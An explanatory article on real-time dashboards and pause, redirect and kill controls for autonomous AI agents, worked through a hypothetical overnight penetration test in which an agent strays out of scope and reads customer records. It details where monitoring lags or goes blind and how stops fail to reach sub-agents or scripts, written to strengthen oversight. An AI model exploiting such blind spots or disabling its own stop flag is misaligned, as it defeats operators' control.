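# Real-time operator dashboards for autonomous AI agents: what must be visible, how fast it must appear, and how pause and kill controls work

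## What the operator of an AI agent watches and can stop

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. Agents write and repair programs, search records and probe computer networks for weaknesses. The operator is the person who watches a running agent and has the authority and the means to intervene. The operator works from a dashboard, a live display for following one or more agents and sending them commands.

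Control rooms in power stations and railways work in much the same way, but an agent chooses its own next step, often within seconds, without a sequence written beforehand. So it matters a great deal what the display shows and whether a stop command takes effect before the agent has done much harm.

### The agent cycle

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or contact a server by itself. FAU's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a university teaching page, says the model "never runs anything". Instead, the model outputs a request, such as one to read a certain file. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as another message. This cycle repeats until the model produces an answer that contains no further requests.

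Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix a program's failing tests. In the first round, the model requests a test run, and the software returns three failures. In the second, the model requests two files and reads them. In the third, it edits one file and reruns the tests, which all pass. In the fourth, it requests nothing, writes one sentence saying that the bug is gone, and the run ends. A larger task can chain dozens of tool calls, and by default the software limits neither the number of rounds nor the spending.

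Supervision takes place between the model's request for an action and its execution, when the software can check, alter or block the request, or hold it for a person to review. Blocking a request stops that action but leaves the agent running. According to Anthropic, the model then receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

Many products run several of these cycles at once, including some for penetration testing, the authorised attack on a client's computers to find weaknesses before a criminal does. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a penetration-testing agent that it says can "run persistently without constant human oversight". Its engineers explain that the product divides work among specialised agents, each configured for particular types of weakness. The security company Invicti starts a separate agent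 for every combination of web path, input parameter and request method. According to its customer guide, *Review agentic pentest results*, it is normal to see 22 agents trying the same kind of attack. Invicti's tests can last up to 24 hours, so a supervisor may have to watch many agents for longer than a working day.

### The running example: a penetration test by night

Suppose an online shop hires a security firm to test its network with an agent. The contract lets the agent attack forty named machines, only between 22:00 and 06:00, and forbids any contact with the production database, which holds the shop's live customer and order records. These terms make up the agent's scope, meaning the systems, data, actions, spending and hours it is permitted.

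Commercial products take similar instructions. In AWS's *Create a penetration test*, the customer enters target domains whose ownership AWS has verified, and may exclude paths, such as one that deletes accounts. The customer can separately list outside services, such as a login provider, that the agent may visit but not attack. XBOW, another vendor, also lets customers set testing hours and request rates. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit software security foundation, has separate entries for time limits, forbidden systems and production databases.

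The example is hard for the operator because right and wrong actions can look identical. Guessing a password on machine 12 is part of the agent's job, but doing the same on a machine outside the permitted list may be a crime. The agent can also affect a forbidden machine through a permitted one. A web server on the list passes its visitors' input to the production database, which is off limits, so a hostile form entry that the agent sends to the server may run inside the database. A filter that only compares addresses with the list would not block it.

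AWS blocks requests at the network level to addresses that aren't on the customer's lists. It also instructs its agent to prove a weakness with mild actions, such as reading a database's version number instead of deleting a table. AWS still warns that the agent may interact with the tested application in unintended ways, and recommends running it against a pre-production system, which doesn't yet serve real customers.

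### One moment on the dashboard

At 02:14 the shop's operator might see something like this (the figures are invented):

| Part of the display | Reading at 02:14 |
|---|---|
| Active tasks | 9 agents running, 31 tasks complete, 2 failed. Agent 6 is sending test input to a form on web server 12. |
| Scope | 27 of 40 permitted machines contacted. Window closes in 3 h 46 min. Contacts with the production database: 0. |
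| Safety control status | Rate limit on, at 30 of 50 requests per second. Kill switch ready. Scope filter: no signal for 90 seconds. |

The last entry changes the meaning of the row above it. If the scope filter also counts contacts with the production database, the zero is 90 seconds old, and agent 6 is handling the kind of input that could reach the database. The count would be zero whether the agent was behaving well or the filter had failed. The screen should therefore show safety control status separately, meaning whether each protective mechanism is on and working.

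Real displays give most of their space to tasks and findings. Invicti's opening screen shows the elapsed time, the number of active agents and a count of weaknesses by severity, which can rise or fall during the test. From there the operator can open an agent's trace, a timestamped log of its reasoning. Banners warn of some problems, such as a firewall in front of the target, but none of the four tabs is devoted to the state of the safety controls. In AWS's product, each task has its own status. AWS's *Task*, a reference page for programmers, lists values that include "in progress", "aborted" and "completed". These statuses show the operator which tasks are still active, but not whether the work is allowed.

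### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can supervise an agent before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a legal scholar's version of this distinction. A "human in the loop" approves the system's output, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene. A person may also examine an output later, once somebody has contested it.

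Approval is the safest of these for any single action, because the agent does nothing until a person consents. A slow answer delays the action but lets no damage through. But if twenty agents each propose an action every thirty seconds, the operator faces forty decisions a minute and more than nineteen thousand in an eight-hour night, which is too many for anyone to consider carefully.

Watching scales better, and for some products it is the main option. AWS tells customers that they cannot preview its agent's plan, because the plan changes with what the agent discovers. They can instead follow the logs in real time and stop the run if it goes in a direction they don't want.

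*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) calls real-time oversight the most consequential stage, because a person can still step in before the system's output takes effect. That reasoning suits a decision on a welfare claim, which can wait in a queue until someone has looked at it, better than it suits the penetration-testing agent. By the time the agent's request to web server 12 appears on the screen, the server has probably answered it. Watching therefore mostly protects the client from the agent's next action, and how much protection it gives depends on the delays between action, display, decision and stop.

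After a run, the security firm can read the whole log without hurry, find when agent 6 strayed, and tighten the scope before the next night, but it is too late to prevent anything in that run.

In practice, operators combine these methods. The shop's agent could scan the forty machines freely while the operator watches, ask for consent before any step that might crash a machine, and leave a complete log to review in the morning. Anthropic's software supports this by letting the developer list tools that run without asking and tools that never run, and optionally refer the remaining requests to a person. Software can also do the approving. XBOW advertises a "safety judge" that reviews every action of its agent before execution. The human operator is then free to watch, but depends on the judge's decisions being correct.

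### Pause, redirect and terminate

At 02:14, the scope filter has stopped reporting, but the operator has no proof that anything has gone wrong. The sensible command is a pause, which stops the nine agents from sending requests but keeps their map of the network, their logged-in sessions and their unfinished tasks so that they can resume. The operator restarts the filter, checks the missing 90 seconds and lets the run continue.

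At 03:00 the shop calls to say that one of the forty machines has just taken over live payments from a broken server and should not be attacked tonight. The operator issues a redirect, a command that changes a running agent's task or limits without ending the run. The redirect removes that machine from the permitted list, and the agent continues its other work.

At 03:20, customer records from the production database appear in an agent's trace. The operator should now terminate, or kill, the run, which means ending it whether or not the current step has finished. This may lose work, and a half-finished step can leave the client's machines in a bad state, but letting the agent keep reading would be worse than either.

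Some products offer only some of these controls. AWS gives customers no control over how many requests its agent sends to the target at once, and advises customers whose systems are struggling to stop the test. An operator who cannot redirect the agent must either tolerate a problem or discard the run.

A button labelled "stop" can also mislead, because the test may not end as soon as the operator presses it. According to AWS's *StopPentestJob*, a test enters a "stopping" state after a stop command and reaches "stopped" only once cleanup is complete. When a user of Invicti's product presses Stop Assessment and confirms, the software still finishes reporting on the findings so far, then marks the test as completed. Neither behaviour is unreasonable, but an operator who has just seen customer records on the screen needs to know when the attacks themselves have stopped, and a status label may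 not show that.

"Kill switch" has also had a political meaning in 2026. In September, Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill then in a US congressional committee, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Hall also reported that experts were debating measures as drastic as cutting power to the servers that run a model. The operator's control ends only one agent's run and leaves the underlying model available to everyone else.

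### What effective oversight requires

A screen and a stop button do not make a supervisor effective. The account that later research on the question most often starts from is that of Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a team of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. An action that averts the harm has to exist. The person has to know that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it, has to be able to carry the action through, and has to want to. From this they derive four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

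- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what each possible intervention would do.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow through with it.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person means to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests.

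On this account, overseers are morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective if they also have the right intentions. The definition is deliberately vague about how much of each is enough. A tool that ranks university applications and a factory robot call for different degrees of power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

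A dashboard can supply much of the epistemic access and, through its controls, part of the causal power. The same work lists factors that help or hinder each condition. Every technical design feature on the list, such as a stop button, an explanation of the system's behaviour or a preselection of outputs for review, supports causal power or epistemic access. None directly supports self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on training, motivation, rest and the design of the job. The list is based on argument rather than measurement and is not presented as complete.

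Design may still indirectly influence an operator's attention and intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and work psychology, argues that a stimulating task helps people stay attentive and that a satisfying one makes good intentions more likely. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Even with a well-designed dashboard, the shop's operator could be half asleep at 03:20, or reluctant to end a test that the firm has promised to deliver by morning.

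The controls on a dashboard may not give the operator real power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a malfunctioning stop button. An organisation can create a similar problem even when the button works. EDPS points out that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. By the strict definition, these operators still have causal power, since an unattractive option is a real one, but if they don't press the button, a client's database can go on leaking.

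Lack of choice also seems to affect how people see their own part in events. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

An attacker can also target any of the four conditions. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat both the overseer and the overseer's software as targets. Somebody may threaten the person on duty, or take the job to sabotage it. Penetration testers have more reason than most to take this risk seriously because they hold a client's passwords and records of its weak points.

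Time pressure can weaken oversight even without an attacker. Sterz and colleagues list it as a hindrance to both causal power and epistemic access, which a dashboard is meant to provide. An operator with ten seconds to act can read less of the trace and has fewer ways to prevent the harm than one with ten minutes.

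## How delays add up before a stop takes effect

The total response time, from the agent's first wrong action to the effective stop, is the sum of five delays. Some of that time passes before the operator notices the wrong action, and the agent keeps working until the stop takes effect.

Suppose that at 03:20 agent 6 begins to read customer records through web server 12. The first read takes 5 seconds to appear on the screen, which is the visibility latency. The operator has eight other agents to follow, and needs 20 seconds to notice the customer names in the trace and another 10 to decide that they are real records rather than test data. Finding the control and sending the command takes 1 second. The stop latency, from the command to the moment when the reads have actually ceased, is 5 seconds. (These are made-up figures, like those on the 02:14 screen. Real people's times vary with the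 task, and the stop latency depends on how the agent's software handles the command.)

The sum is 5 + 20 + 10 + 1 + 5 = 41 seconds. If agent 6 carries out 2 actions a second, it makes 82 more reads after the first one. In general:

*actions before the stop = action rate × total response time*

With this formula the security firm can compare possible improvements before paying for any of them:

| Change | Total response time | Actions before the stop |
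|---|---|---|
| None | 41 s | 82 |
| Display delay falls from 5 s to 1 s | 37 s | 74 |
| An alert cuts noticing from 20 s to 5 s | 26 s | 52 |
| Faster display and alert together | 22 s | 44 |
| Agent slows to 1 action a second | 41 s | 41 |

The faster display prevents 8 actions and the alert prevents 30. Even if the display had no delay and the operator noticed the problem immediately, deciding, sending the command and stopping the agent would still take 16 seconds, during which the agent would perform 32 actions.

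Slowing the agent down saves the most in this example, and it doesn't require anyone to react faster. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) similarly argues that a deliberate pace in programming work preserves opportunities for people to intervene. It acknowledges that monitoring in parallel or reviewing afterwards can sometimes provide meaningful oversight at full speed. Here, though, a review the next morning would come too late for the customers whose records agent 6 is reading. At the slower pace, the test covers half as much before the window closes at 06:00.

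The rate in the formula has to include every agent that the fault affects. If the scope filter fails for all nine agents, the rate is the 30 requests per second shown on the 02:14 screen, and 1,230 unchecked requests go through in 41 seconds.

### Working back from the damage the client can bear

The shop cares more about the damage than the delay, so it makes sense to start with the number of further actions it can tolerate and calculate the allowable delay from that. If the shop can tolerate at most N further actions and the agent acts at rate r, the total response time must stay below N/r.

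With N = 50 and 2 actions a second, the limit is 25 seconds. An operator with an alert takes 26 seconds and just misses it, but adding a faster display cuts the time to 22. With N = 10 the limit is 5 seconds, and the stop latency alone uses that up, so training the operator would not change the result. The firm could instead slow the agent to less than one action every 4.1 seconds, if the test can still finish at that pace.

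A more general check subtracts the delays that the operator doesn't cause. Display, sending and stopping take 11 seconds in the original example, which leaves the operator N/r minus 11 seconds to notice and decide. If that is less time than a person needs to read and understand a line of the trace, no human can meet the limit. The system then needs a control that acts first, either an automatic block, which refuses the action in software, or an approval gate, where the agent waits for a person's consent.

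For some actions, such as deleting the shop's order table, N is zero because even one is too many. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not be effective against agents, and that rollback may be impossible after an irreversible action. A faster kill switch doesn't solve this problem, because the operator can press it only after the deletion has begun.

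An automatic block suits rules that someone can write in advance, such as a list of permitted addresses. A gate suits cases that need judgement, but takes up the operator's attention. If one action in a hundred needs consent, an agent working at 2 actions a second sends a request every 50 seconds, or 576 times in an eight-hour night. At one in a thousand, it sends about 58. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), approval requests that are too frequent or too hurried can make reviews worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing intervention points by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability.

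An approval gate need not stop all other work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes using software to trace which planned actions depend on the one awaiting consent, and suspending only those while the rest continue. After the person answers, the software rechecks the dependent actions against current data before running them. The proposal is partly meant to protect oversight, because a gate that blocks all work gives an organisation a reason to reduce it. In the shop's test, agent 6 could wait for permission to write to a form while the other eight agents kept scanning.

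### Where the display delay comes from

Before the operator can see an action, the agent's software has to record it, add the record to a batch and send the batch to a server, and then the screen has to refresh.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring tools use, can delay recording. It represents an operation as a "span" with a start and an end. Newberg (2024), chief technology officer of the monitoring company Embrace, points out that software cannot export a span until the operation has completed. If agent 6 spends 90 seconds copying a table, a display built only on spans does not show the copy until it is complete. Newberg was writing about mobile apps, for which his company built snapshots of unfinished spans, but an agent's long-running tool calls raise the same problem. The simplest remedy is to create a separate record when the action starts.

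The record may also lack details the operator needs. According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, the company's agent software by default exports the names of tools and how long they ran, but not the content that the agent reads and writes. A developer must switch on details such as file paths and shell commands. Without them, the operator would see that agent 6 had run a command, but not which machine it targeted. The default makes sense because a penetration tester's commands can contain a client's passwords.

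Software often sends records in batches because this uses fewer resources than sending them singly, but it also delays them. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* sets a default interval of 1 second for logs, 5 seconds for traces and 60 seconds for metrics, which are running totals and measurements. An export may take up to 30 seconds before it times out. Anthropic's defaults are 5 seconds for logs and traces and 60 seconds for metrics, and a developer can shorten all three to 1 second. If the on-screen count of production database contacts comes from a metric with the default interval, agent 6 could make about 120 contacts while the count still showed zero.

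Killing an agent can also destroy evidence. Anthropic warns that killing the process before it shuts down properly loses any records still in the batch. These records cover the last few seconds before the kill and are probably the ones an investigator would most want to read.

Any step that runs on a fixed schedule adds a predictable delay. If the screen refreshes every P seconds, an action can take up to P seconds to appear. The average wait is P/2 if actions are equally likely to fall at any point in the interval. Delays from separate steps add up, so a 5-second batch followed by a 10-second refresh delays an action by 7.5 seconds on average and 15 at worst. In 15 seconds, an agent taking 2 actions a second can take 30 actions before the operator sees the first.

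CloudTrail, Amazon's record of the commands that people and programs issue in its cloud, is a real system of this kind. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives its typical average delay as about 5 minutes, without a guarantee. In *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Cox (2023) measured the delay over a week in the accounts of his security company, Tracebit, by comparing the time of each event with the time its log file arrived in storage. The average delay was about 2.5 minutes and the 99th percentile just over 5, as the P/2 rule predicts for a 5-minute buffer.

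In a region with very little activity, though, nearly every event took the full 5 minutes. According to Cox, the first event starts the timer, and later events join the same file. The delays closely fitted this pattern when he checked samples of 1,000 events from each account and region. An isolated event in a quiet region therefore waits longest, and Cox remarks that an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would choose such a region. He wonders whether making a harmless call every 30 seconds would shorten the wait. On his model it should, because a real event would usually join a file whose timer was already running.

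### Why the slow cases matter more than the median

Fewer than one in 3,000 of Cox's events took longer than 10 minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and he found nothing unusual about the events that arrived hours late. The median doesn't reflect such delays. Suppose a dashboard shows 99% of actions within a second and the rest after 5 minutes. Its median delay is a second or less, but if an agent takes 2 actions a second for eight hours, 576 of its 57,600 actions will appear 5 minutes late. If the first wrong action is among them and nothing else reveals it, the agent can take 600 more actions before the operator can notice the problem.

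The number of steps makes this worse. If each of the five delays stays within its target 95% of the time, and they vary independently, all five do so only 77% of the time (0.95^5). The total may still be on target in the other 23%, because a quick stop can make up for a slow screen. But assuming independence is optimistic, because an overloaded network can delay both the display and the stop command, and the misbehaving agent may be the cause of the overload.

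For these reasons, a requirement should specify a high percentile and a maximum for the total response time. A system that averages two seconds can sometimes take much longer.

### When a frozen display looks calm

A display delay can last indefinitely if monitoring data stops arriving. In Anthropic's agent software, a small helper program can supply the credentials for sending this data. Anthropic says that if the helper fails, the monitoring server receives nothing from that session until the helper works again. The agent may be as busy as before, but the operator sees a trace with no new lines. Unless the dashboard shows the age of its data, the operator can't tell this failure from an agent waiting for a slow reply.

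Similar delays preceded the blackout that left 50 million people in North America without power on 14 August 2003. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, the alarm software had locked up in an endless loop. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the company had no periodic check on the software, so its computer support staff did not know about the failure for at least 40 minutes, from 14:14 to 14:54, and they did not then tell the control-room operators. The first power line failed at 15:05 without an alarm. IT World Canada reported that the malfunction continued until 15:42, when the lights in the company's control facility flickered.

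By then three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees. Operators did not know about the lines and took no action because the alarm was not working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. One cause listed in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* is that FirstEnergy lacked procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working.

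A dashboard can reduce this danger by showing how old each reading is and greying out any that are too old. The 02:14 screen showed the age of the scope filter's last signal, but not the age of its count of contacts with the production database.

### How quickly a missing heartbeat raises an alarm

A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows a component is still running. Suppose the scope filter sends one every p seconds and the dashboard raises an alarm after m missed signals in a row. The alarm comes m × p seconds after the last heartbeat that arrived. Detection therefore takes nearly mp seconds if the filter fails just after sending a heartbeat, and just over (m − 1)p if it fails just before the next one is due, plus the transport delay in either case. With p = 2 and m = 3, that is 4 to 6 seconds before adding the transport delay.

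*Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD)* (Katz and Ward, 2010), a standard for detecting a failed connection between two network devices, uses the same arithmetic. It multiplies the agreed interval between packets by the permitted number of missed packets. It also requires each sender to shorten its intervals by a random amount of up to 25%, so that senders don't all end up sending packets at the same time.

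With these settings, the alarm should have sounded 6 seconds after the last heartbeat. At 02:14 the screen showed 90 seconds without a heartbeat, so the alarm was 84 seconds overdue. In those 90 seconds, an agent working at 2 actions a second would have taken 180 actions, with no proof that the filter was checking any of them.

Suppose instead that the alarm works, and the filter fails just after a heartbeat. Ignoring transport delay, the alarm takes 6 seconds to go off, the operator takes 5 seconds to notice it and 10 to decide, and the stop command takes 1 second to send and 5 to take effect. In those 27 seconds, the agent takes 54 unfiltered actions. If the missing heartbeat pauses the agent automatically, only the first 6 seconds and the last 5 remain, and the agent takes 22 unfiltered actions.

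Shortening p and lowering m speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely, because a slow component looks the same from outside as one that has crashed. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 failure-detection methods on four computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. In runs without crashes and with ten heartbeats a second, allowing half a second for detection instead of a tenth cut the lowest achievable false-alarm rate more than a thousandfold.

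Sending heartbeats more often helped mainly when detection had to be very fast. With a detection limit of a tenth of a second, sending a hundred heartbeats a second produced a false-alarm rate 99% lower than sending ten. With a limit of half a second, sending ten did slightly better.

Some gaps between heartbeats are long enough to trigger a false alarm at any reasonable setting. In one of these 24-hour recordings, with heartbeats every 10 milliseconds, the median gap was 10 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 18, but one gap lasted 219.7 seconds even though the computer had not crashed. The p = 2, m = 3 rule would have raised a false alarm, and an automatic halt would have interrupted the night's work for nothing. This is a good reason to make the automatic response a pause, which wastes a few minutes if the alarm is false, and to leave termination to the operator.

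The heartbeat also has to come from the part that does the work. When FirstEnergy's alarm software hung, a signal that only confirmed its server had power might well have continued. A more convincing test is to send a harmless marked request through the scope filter every few seconds and show on the dashboard when the last one came through.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats all actions as equally harmful. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, and that one higher-level command may replace many small steps and have larger consequences if it is wrong. Of 82 actions, 81 might be harmless page requests and one a command that empties a table. The firm can account for this by applying the formula separately to each class of action. It can set a high N for page requests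 and an N of zero for anything that alters data, which means those actions need a gate or a block.

The rate also varies. An agent may spend ten seconds producing its next request, then start a script that sends hundreds of messages in one second. The firm should base its estimate on the highest rate it expects, or cap the rate.

The time to notice a problem is the least reliable number in the sum, because it depends on the operator's workload. If the operator looks at each of nine agents in turn for 10 seconds, a round takes 90 seconds, and the P/2 rule gives an average wait of about 45 seconds before the operator looks at the right one. With 22 agents, the number that Invicti calls normal for one kind of attack, the average wait is 110 seconds and the longest is 220. Alerts avoid this wait only for the problems they detect.

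An operator looking at the right agent may still not recognise the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that oversight capacity depends on the available evidence as well as the reviewer's workload. Each of agent 6's reads might look like an ordinary page request, and the operator may need to see twenty of them before the pattern becomes clear. The 20 seconds in the example assume that the trace shows customer names, which a person can recognise. If it shows only tool names and run times, the operator may never notice, in which case the formula gives no finite delay.

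## How pause and terminate commands stop a running agent

At the shop, agent 6 made its first wrong read at 03:20:00, and the operator sent the terminate command 36 seconds later. The agent took another 5 seconds to stop, a delay called stop latency, while the command passed through several programs.

The dashboard sends the command to a control server, which forwards it to the harness. The harness must read the command, stop asking the model for new steps, and handle any tool that is still running. That tool may already have sent a request to web server 12, which may have passed a query to the production database. The reads stop only when the database has finished or dropped that query and nothing remains that could send another.

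A cooperative stop relies on the agent's own program to check for a command between steps and end itself. In an enforced stop, outside software kills the process, blocks its network connection or revokes its credentials, whatever the program is doing.

### Asking the agent's program to stop

The simplest cooperative stop is a flag that the program checks before every action. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) added one to a deliberately endless loop that calls a simulated tool, with each call taking 0.2 seconds. The loop ends at the first check after someone sets the flag, so it stops within about 0.2 seconds. If the tool instead took 90 seconds to copy a table, the loop could take 90 seconds to stop. Hemingway's loop also has a separate cap that ends it after 50 steps, even if nobody sets the flag.

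Hemingway argues that the flag must sit where the agent cannot change it, or a misbehaving agent could switch itself back on. His demonstration uses an environment variable, a setting that a process receives when it starts, but he suggests a shared database or flag service for real use. That change is essential because changes made to the variable from outside do not normally reach a process that is already running. The demonstration also lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, whereas he recommends that real agents halt when their controls fail.

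LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has a cooperative stop called "drain". A LangGraph agent works in rounds called supersteps, each of which runs one step or several in parallel. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, drain takes effect only between rounds. A running step finishes first, and a failing step that is set to retry keeps retrying until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. If a network scan has three attempts of 60 seconds each, the operator could wait three minutes. A developer can shorten the wait by having the step check for the drain request and skip time-consuming work. Drain does not kill running steps, so LangChain advises adding a timeout and forced cancellation where the stop needs a firm upper limit.

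Slack, the workplace messaging service, shows a stop button beside agents that other companies connect to it. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, clicking the button sends a notice to the agent's app. The app should then stop its work, clean up, confirm to the user that it has stopped and change the session's status. Because the app carries out these steps itself, a fault in its stopping code could let it report that it has stopped while it keeps working.

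### Forcing it to stop

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, asks first and uses force later. It runs programs in pods, groups of one or more isolated containers. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* sets out what happens when somebody deletes a pod:

1. Kubernetes records a deadline, by default 30 seconds away.
2. It runs a clean-up command if the developer has supplied one, then sends the main process in each container a TERM signal, a request to end.
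3. At the deadline it sends a KILL signal to every process still running, which ends them without a chance to clean up.

A clean-up command that is still running at the deadline gets 2 more seconds. If the local Kubernetes manager restarts during the wait, the full grace period starts again.

If agent 6 ignored the TERM signal, the default grace period would increase the stop latency from 5 seconds to 30. The total response time would rise from 41 seconds to 66, and the number of further reads from 82 to 132. A program that responds properly to TERM ends sooner, and the firm can also shorten the grace period.

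The firm can also block the agent's route to the client's machines at the start of the grace period but leave its route to the monitoring server open. The agent then cannot start new attacks but still has time to send its last batch of records. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes switches that isolate an agent and revoke its credentials. It places them in a control system separate from the model's reasoning, so the agent cannot ignore, override or disable them.

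### How agent frameworks handle an interrupt

Pause and terminate commands take effect at different points in current frameworks. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose the point. AgentScope can cancel work in the middle of a step (*Interrupt Agent*). *Managed Agents*, a guide to Anthropic's hosted agents, describes an interrupt that goes ahead of any messages waiting for the agent.

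| Framework and command | When it takes effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph: drain | After the current superstep | A saved checkpoint from which the run can resume |
| OpenAI Agents SDK: cancel | Immediately by default, or after the current turn if the developer chooses | A record of the run, which the software may still be saving |
| Anthropic Managed Agents: interrupt | In the middle of a task | An idle session |
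| AgentScope: cancel | During the model's output or a tool call | A consistent conversation that can continue with a new message |

When AgentScope interrupts an agent, only the agent's own program stops immediately. AgentScope uses a Python feature that interrupts a program while it waits for a result, but a remote server that has already received a request may keep processing it.

The command also has to reach the process running the agent. According to Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume*, version 6 of that framework returned an error if a different process received the interrupt. Version 7 instead writes the request to shared storage. In Helix Agents, an interrupt saves the agent's state, while an abort ends the run permanently.

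Some systems also let the operator redirect an agent during a run. OpenAI says that on its hosted agent service, a message that arrives while the agent is working steers the current turn. This makes it easy to change a task, but it works only if the model follows the message. When the shop withdraws a machine from the test at 03:00, the operator should therefore change the scope filter as well as tell the agent.

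### What a stop can leave running

A process cannot recall a request it has already sent. If a web server has started a 40-second database query for an agent, the query may run to its end after the agent has been terminated. Cutting the connection keeps the answer from reaching the agent, but a command that changes data may still take effect. If the database limits queries to 10 seconds, a query can outlast the stop by at most about 10 seconds, plus the time the database takes to cancel it.

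Agents can start programs that keep running after the agent itself is interrupted. *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, a change to OpenAI's Codex programming agent, made its interrupt end the agent's turn but leave background terminals running. A separate command, "/stop", closes them. This lets a programmer keep a test server running while correcting the agent, but an operator who interrupts a penetration test could leave a password-guessing script running. The remedy is to run everything the agent starts inside one container and kill that container. The remaining delay is then the container's grace period.

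An agent may delegate work to sub-agents. On OpenAI's service, up to six sub-agents can run at once by default when a developer enables delegation. They can use the main agent's files and inherit its connections to outside tools, including the credentials, according to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*. A stop command that reaches only the main agent could therefore leave the sub-agents with the access they need to keep working.

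Anthropic's hosted service interrupts every active thread in a session unless the command names one. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, a separate shortcut kills all background sub-agents, and the user must press it twice within 3 seconds to confirm. More generally, a control server can keep a register of every agent in a run so that a stop command reaches them all. It should block new sub-agents before it stops the existing ones, or a new one could start while the command is spreading. Stopping the whole run takes as long as the slowest agent takes to end.

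**Queued and scheduled jobs.** OpenAI's cancel command ends only the current turn, but developers can schedule automations that start a new session for each run. If the security firm had scheduled a scan every 15 minutes and the operator cancelled one at 03:20, the next could still start at 03:30. Stackwell's *AI agent kill switch*, a personal blog post, lists stopping the agent but not the queue as a mistake, because the accumulated work causes the next outage.

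The operator's command should suspend schedules and freeze the queue. Each job can also carry the number of the run that created it, so the program that starts the job can first check whether that run is still allowed. A job that passed this check just before the stop still requires a separate kill command.

**Access tokens.** A server accepts an access token in place of a password. Many servers check only the token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. Suppose agent 6 received a one-hour token at 03:00. A script that survived the 03:20 stop could use the token until 04:00, making about 4,800 more requests at 2 a second. Tokens that last five minutes would reduce the maximum to 600. A server that checks with the issuer on every request can reject a revoked token within seconds, but it then depends on the issuer being available. Blocking network access gives protection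 until the tokens expire.

### What a pause must save

When an operator pauses an agent, the software has to save the agent's conversation with the model, its place in the task, its results so far, any pending approvals, the data needed to restore its logged-in sessions, and a list of actions whose outcomes are still unknown.

LangChain offers three settings for saving a LangGraph agent's state. In "exit" mode, the software saves only when the run finishes, fails with an error or pauses for a person, so killing the agent suddenly mid-run loses the intermediate state. In "async" mode, it saves each step while the next one runs, with a small risk of losing a checkpoint in a crash. In "sync" mode, it finishes each save before starting the next step, which is slower. Sync mode suits the penetration test because the operator may have to kill the agent without notice.

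LangGraph also has a pause that developers write into the program, for example before a dangerous action. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the software saves the state, waits indefinitely for an answer, and then reruns the interrupted step from the beginning. Suppose a step guesses three passwords and then pauses for consent to try a fourth. When the operator agrees, the step repeats the first three guesses, which locks the customer out if the shop's system locks accounts after five failures.

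To avoid repeating operations when an agent resumes, LangChain tells developers to wrap each one that affects the outside world in a separate "task". The software records the task's result and reuses it on resumption. But a task that started and did not finish runs again, so LangChain also recommends operations that have no further effect when repeated. For other operations, the program should check whether the first attempt succeeded before trying again.

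### Resuming on old information

Even a perfect copy of the agent's state can be out of date when the agent resumes after a pause. Chen and colleagues point out that agents operating computers often work from delayed or stale information, and that even a short delay between checking something and acting on it can invalidate the check. A pause can extend that delay to hours.

Suppose the operator pauses the test at 02:14 and resumes it at 03:10, but at 03:00 the shop moved live payments to one of the forty machines. If the software restores the list of permitted machines it saved at 02:14, the agent may attack that machine. Before allowing the next action, the software should load the current scope, check that the testing window is still open, and confirm that logins and earlier findings are still valid.

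Changing an agent's configuration may not affect a session that is already running. On OpenAI's hosted service, updates to a saved agent apply only to new sessions. If a firm removed a dangerous tool from the saved agent and then continued an old session, the tool could still be available in that session.

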